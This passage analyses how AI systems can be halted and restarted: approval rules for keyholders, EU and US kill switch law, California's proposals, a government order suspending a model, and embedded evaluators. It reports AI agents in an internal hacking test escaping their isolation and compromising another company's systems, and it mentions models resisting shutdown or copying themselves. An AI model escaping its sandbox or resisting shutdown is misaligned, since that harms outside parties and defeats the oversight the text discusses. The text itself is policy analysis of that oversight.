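An earlier suggestion for the retailer was that its hosting provider should hold the most dangerous powers and phone the owner before using them. That protects the business from its administrator, but not from the owner. The provider could bind him only if it had instructions to wait three days before changing the gate at his request, and to notify someone he can't dismiss, such as the bank that lends him money. He would have to sign those instructions while he was calm, long before he wanted to break them.

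The delay should apply only to changing the gate itself. If the gate wrongly blocks a repair at 02:10, the administrator can use the ordinary override route, and anyone can still halt the agents immediately.

A larger company could divide the power to change its gate among several keyholders. Suppose a change needs *k* approvals, and *m* of the keyholders depend on the chief executive for their jobs. At least *k* − *m* approvals must then come from people who don't. With five keyholders, three of them employees, a rule of three approvals gives no protection, because the employees can satisfy it on their own. A rule of four requires at least one outsider, but the company then can't change its gate if two keyholders are away, which is acceptable for a change that is never urgent. The outsiders might be directors, auditors, or the independent evaluators that some AI companies have promised to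 admit. If the chief executive can appoint and remove keyholders, he can raise *m* until no outsider's approval is needed, so someone else must hold that power.

The retailer's owner could still escape the gate by canceling the contract and moving the whole database to a provider that has none. That would probably take several weeks and require help from his administrators, who would have time to ask why.

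## What the law requires and who outside the company can stop or restart a system

The bank and the hosting provider have a say over the retailer's gate only because the owner signed a contract giving them one. A law could let someone outside a company halt its systems, or keep them halted, whether or not the owner agrees. Lawmakers proposed several such powers in 2026, and in June the US government used an export-control order to much the same effect. Nearly all of these texts are about companies that build or sell AI, so working out what they require of the people who run a system takes some care.

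### A stop button for the person in charge

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who can get credit. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output (paragraph 4(d)) and interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (paragraph 4(e), which Perez quotes).

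Both provisions give a person power over the system, but neither entitles an administrator to run a repair script that a gate has blocked or limits what she may do to the database herself.

Paragraph 5 does limit people who use systems that identify someone at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

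One person can therefore stop such a system, but normally two must agree before anyone acts on its output. This resembles the asymmetric rule for halts, except that the second person confirms an output. Article 14 has no rule about who may restart a system after someone stops it.

Perez adds that the stop requirement leaves open who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. At 02:10 the retailer's agents are no longer deleting anything, but 1,800 customers will be unable to log in that morning. It isn't obvious whether the halted database is in a safe state.

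Article 14 does not yet apply in practice. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A program that merges duplicate addresses would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

### Who would pay under the AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal text in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It had not become law by December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

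Representatives Lieu and Moran's bill would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system developed with more than $100m of computing power, if they earned at least $500m from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) also mentions the ability to throttle a system, but the bill would only require the department to consider making that mandatory.

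The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn operators and users as far as is practical, and confirm that it has complied, which inspectors would check.

Under the bill, the company would pay fines of up to $2m a day for most violations and up to $20m a day for violating the emergency provisions. An employee who ignored a shutdown order would not pay a fine, although the department could subpoena their testimony.

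A covered incident includes "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a model. The wording doesn't require the saboteur to be a machine, unlike a neighbouring clause on concealment, which specifies that the AI must do the concealing. An administrator who quietly restarted a model after a shutdown order could therefore expose her employer to further federal action.

Under another of the bill's definitions, an AI system changing its own safety restrictions counts as a loss of control only if the developer or operator did not authorise the change. The bill doesn't define "operator", but an administrator who deliberately removes a limit would probably not trigger this clause. The clause doesn't restrict what the people in charge of the system can authorise.

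The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. That exclusion might cover the most serious incident of 2026, which began in a test. In July, according to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an internal test of their hacking skills. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they left its controlled environment, but the bill's text is unclear on this.

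The bill also has few provisions for lifting an order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer in that time, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force meanwhile. A company that received a mistaken order at noon on Monday and petitioned at noon on Wednesday might wait until the following Monday without getting an answer. Defying the order for those seven days could cost $140m. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill sets no expiry date for the order and no test for deciding that a model is safe to run again.

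### When a shutdown order should end

California has gone further on this point, but only in its plans. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that instructs state officials, not AI companies. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that it directed a state agency to speed up two new laws on independent auditing and to convene experts. The experts' tasks included advising on a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not itself require a switch. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

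The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the authority to order an immediate emergency shutdown among the recommendations that appeared in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how an order would begin and end, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* gives more technical detail.

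| | Federal bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies an order | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Who gives it | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials, if the developer can't or won't contain the danger |
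| During a challenge | A petition for reconsideration does not suspend the order | The order applies at once, but the developer can ask a court for a temporary injunction |
| When it ends | No rule | Officials rescind it once the imminent danger has passed |
| Afterwards | The department checks compliance and reports to Congress | The state's Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its safety guidance |
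| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |

California's rule about ending an order is better than having none, but someone has to judge whether the danger has passed. The developer knows the model best but is losing money every hour, while officials are under less commercial pressure but may not understand the repair. Deciding whether to issue an order in the first place is no easier. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that words such as "emergency" require a judgement and give officials nothing to measure. It makes the same complaint about the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal outlined on 19 November, which would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

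According to Al Bayan, the California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to shut down. An order to the developer is useful only while the developer can still reach the model. For models within reach, the report recommends that companies prepare containment plans with their cloud providers and that independent specialists periodically test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

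CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a recommendation to extend California's protection of AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. An engineer who lost her job after refusing a chief executive's order to bypass a halt could then still report the order with some protection.

California has no power yet to order such a shutdown. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before Newsom leaves office. Lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

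### Seven binding rules out of forty

Much of what experts and officials have written about stopping AI is not legally binding. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents lists ten principles for managing their risks, including least privilege, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. The consensus is, in its own words, "not a policy document", so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. It assigns responsibility for agents jointly to developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, on the grounds that none of them can make an agent reliable and secure alone.

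Britain has no kill switch law. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. The National Cyber Security Centre asks companies to decide in advance who can stop an AI agent, but this is only guidance.

Only seven of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume. These questions matter most to the administrator who wants to run a repair at 02:10. If nobody has to preserve the halted database, a well-meant repair could destroy the evidence of what the agents did.

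Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents, using a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, no one stopped the system.

Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the coding mostly listed legal or institutional authority as missing for economic, informational and societal harms. For physical harms and AI agents, it mostly listed the technical means as missing. A new law would therefore do little about many agent incidents unless it also made companies build a working way to halt their systems, as H.R. 9917 would.

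The 80% figure should be read with caution because a system that someone stops before it does harm may never become a reported incident. The true share of dangerous systems that people stop could therefore be much higher. Incident reports may also leave out a stop that did happen. Using two models guards against the quirks of one, but they may both misread a vague report in the same way. The count also concerns AI systems, so it doesn't measure how often a halt should have stopped an operator.

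### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The clearest case of an outside halt that applied to a developer's own staff came from an export rule. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

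Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. An Axios report that Perez cites put the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

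Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. The directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated, so most of what they know about its contents comes from Anthropic, which opposed it. An executive order signed a week earlier dealt with the risks of advanced AI but, according to Perez, did not provide a legal basis for the directive.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Perez thinks existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return, with evidence required along the way.

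The directive was an odd way to halt people's work because it selected staff by citizenship. That makes sense if the aim is to keep a technology from other countries, but citizenship has little to do with who is likely to misuse a model or mistype a command. Under the directive's terms, a careless American administrator could keep working. A careful Canadian colleague would have been excluded from testing the repair that the government wanted, even if she understood the classifiers best.

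The directive was narrow, but Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everybody, because it had no finer control. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend individual accounts and patterns of use. This would make some partial halts possible, but not one based on information about users that the company has never collected.

If the retailer's 40 agents had been running on Fable 5, they would all have stopped on 12 June, perhaps halfway through a merge, and none of the three administrators could have lifted the halt. The administrators could still have logged in to the database and finished the merge by hand, because the order stopped the model but did not affect their own access. A company that wants to keep working through such a halt needs a second model, ideally from another vendor, and people who still know how to do the job without a model.

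### What an evaluator inside the company can do

Outsiders other than governments might also hold some of the power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who work inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with access comparable to an employee's. They could inspect monitoring systems, training environments and unreleased models, interview staff, and read agents' logs and incident reports. Banks and nuclear plants already host inspectors in a similar way.

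AI companies have twice let outside groups investigate their systems. In March 2026, one staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

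In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators the same kind of employee-like access. Both are public promises by the people the evaluators would check, and either company could presumably withdraw its promise, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluator who can report a danger but can't stop it. They list four options for when an evaluator finds something serious: no formal procedure, telling a senior employee responsible for safety, telling an independent body such as the board, or telling a government. They recommend telling the senior employee as a starting point, the board for serious or unresolved concerns, and eventually a government body where other mechanisms have failed. The evaluators would also publish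 a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control, although the company could redact sensitive information.

Reporting may still restrain some people. An executive who wants to switch off a safeguard quietly knows that an outsider may see it in the logs and include it in the next report. But the three areas that Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover first mainly concern the AI: the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions, and the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). To check operators as well, evaluators would need a copy of the record of every override, including those by senior staff, that nobody at the company can edit.

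Auditors would also need to be free to give bad news. CalMatters quotes a METR staff member, Rif Saurous, telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. The state's experts suggest that officials, rather than the companies, might assign auditors to evaluations. They also want California to license auditors and be able to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence.

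### Why give an outsider the switch?

The best reason to let outsiders stop a system is that the people it harms are often outside the company too. Hugging Face successfully defended its own systems against OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't order the agents to stop and didn't know whose they were. OpenAI traced the intrusion to itself four days later. During those four days, a regulator with the power to halt the agents wouldn't have known where to send the order. Outside authority is therefore of limited use without quick reporting and some way to trace an agent to its owner.

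A chief executive also has a harder time dismissing an outsider than an employee, and the risk of such dismissals is a weakness in Forethought's proposals for binding leaders. If a state official or a court has to approve a restart, the chief executive can't avoid that requirement by replacing the company's own approvers.

People with the power to stop a system may not use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt caught in the steps and tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Outside keyholders could behave like the riders if each assumes that another is watching, so someone must be made responsible for stopping the system.

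Government control carries a serious risk of political misuse. A government that can halt a model without publishing its reasons could do so to punish a company that criticised it, or to help a competitor. Nothing in Perez's account shows that this happened in June, but the directive's secrecy makes that difficult to rule out. Published reasons and quick access to a court would reduce this risk. So would an automatic expiry date, because the government would have to justify the halt again while the company works on a repair.

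Engineers worry more about slow repairs. Officials who must approve a repair need to understand it, and the US nuclear regulator worried that its on-site staff might not be qualified to judge in an emergency. Even competent officials may prefer to wait, since people will blame them for a disaster after a restart but rarely for an extra week of downtime. Hospitals or utilities that depend on the halted model would suffer from the delay. H.R. 9917 directs the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

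Each additional keyholder gives attackers another target. Suppose five organisations hold credentials for halting a model and lifting the halt, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing them to an intruder, independently of the others. If any one of them can halt the model alone, the chance that an intruder gains that power within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If lifting a halt takes two of the five, the chance that intruders obtain enough credentials to lift one is only about 0.4%. Letting more organisations halt the model alone therefore makes false halts more likely, though requiring two to lift a halt reduces the risk of an early restart. Attackers might find a false halt worthwhile in itself if thousands of businesses rely on the model.

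These figures are a reason to give outsiders a say in lifting a halt before giving many of them the power to impose one. The developer's own staff can usually stop a model faster than outsiders can, but they have a commercial reason to restart it too soon. An outsider who doesn't share that reason is more useful in deciding when to restart. One government body might still need the power to impose a halt if a company refuses to act.

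During a halt, a developer's engineers could start repairs without waiting for the outsider. They could train a new classifier and test it on a copy of the model that is cut off from customers and the internet, while an embedded evaluator watches and the log records their commands. They would need the outsider's agreement only before making the model available to the public again. The retailer's administrator could likewise make her repair in a separate table straight away, and would need the hosting provider's approval only before restarting the agents.
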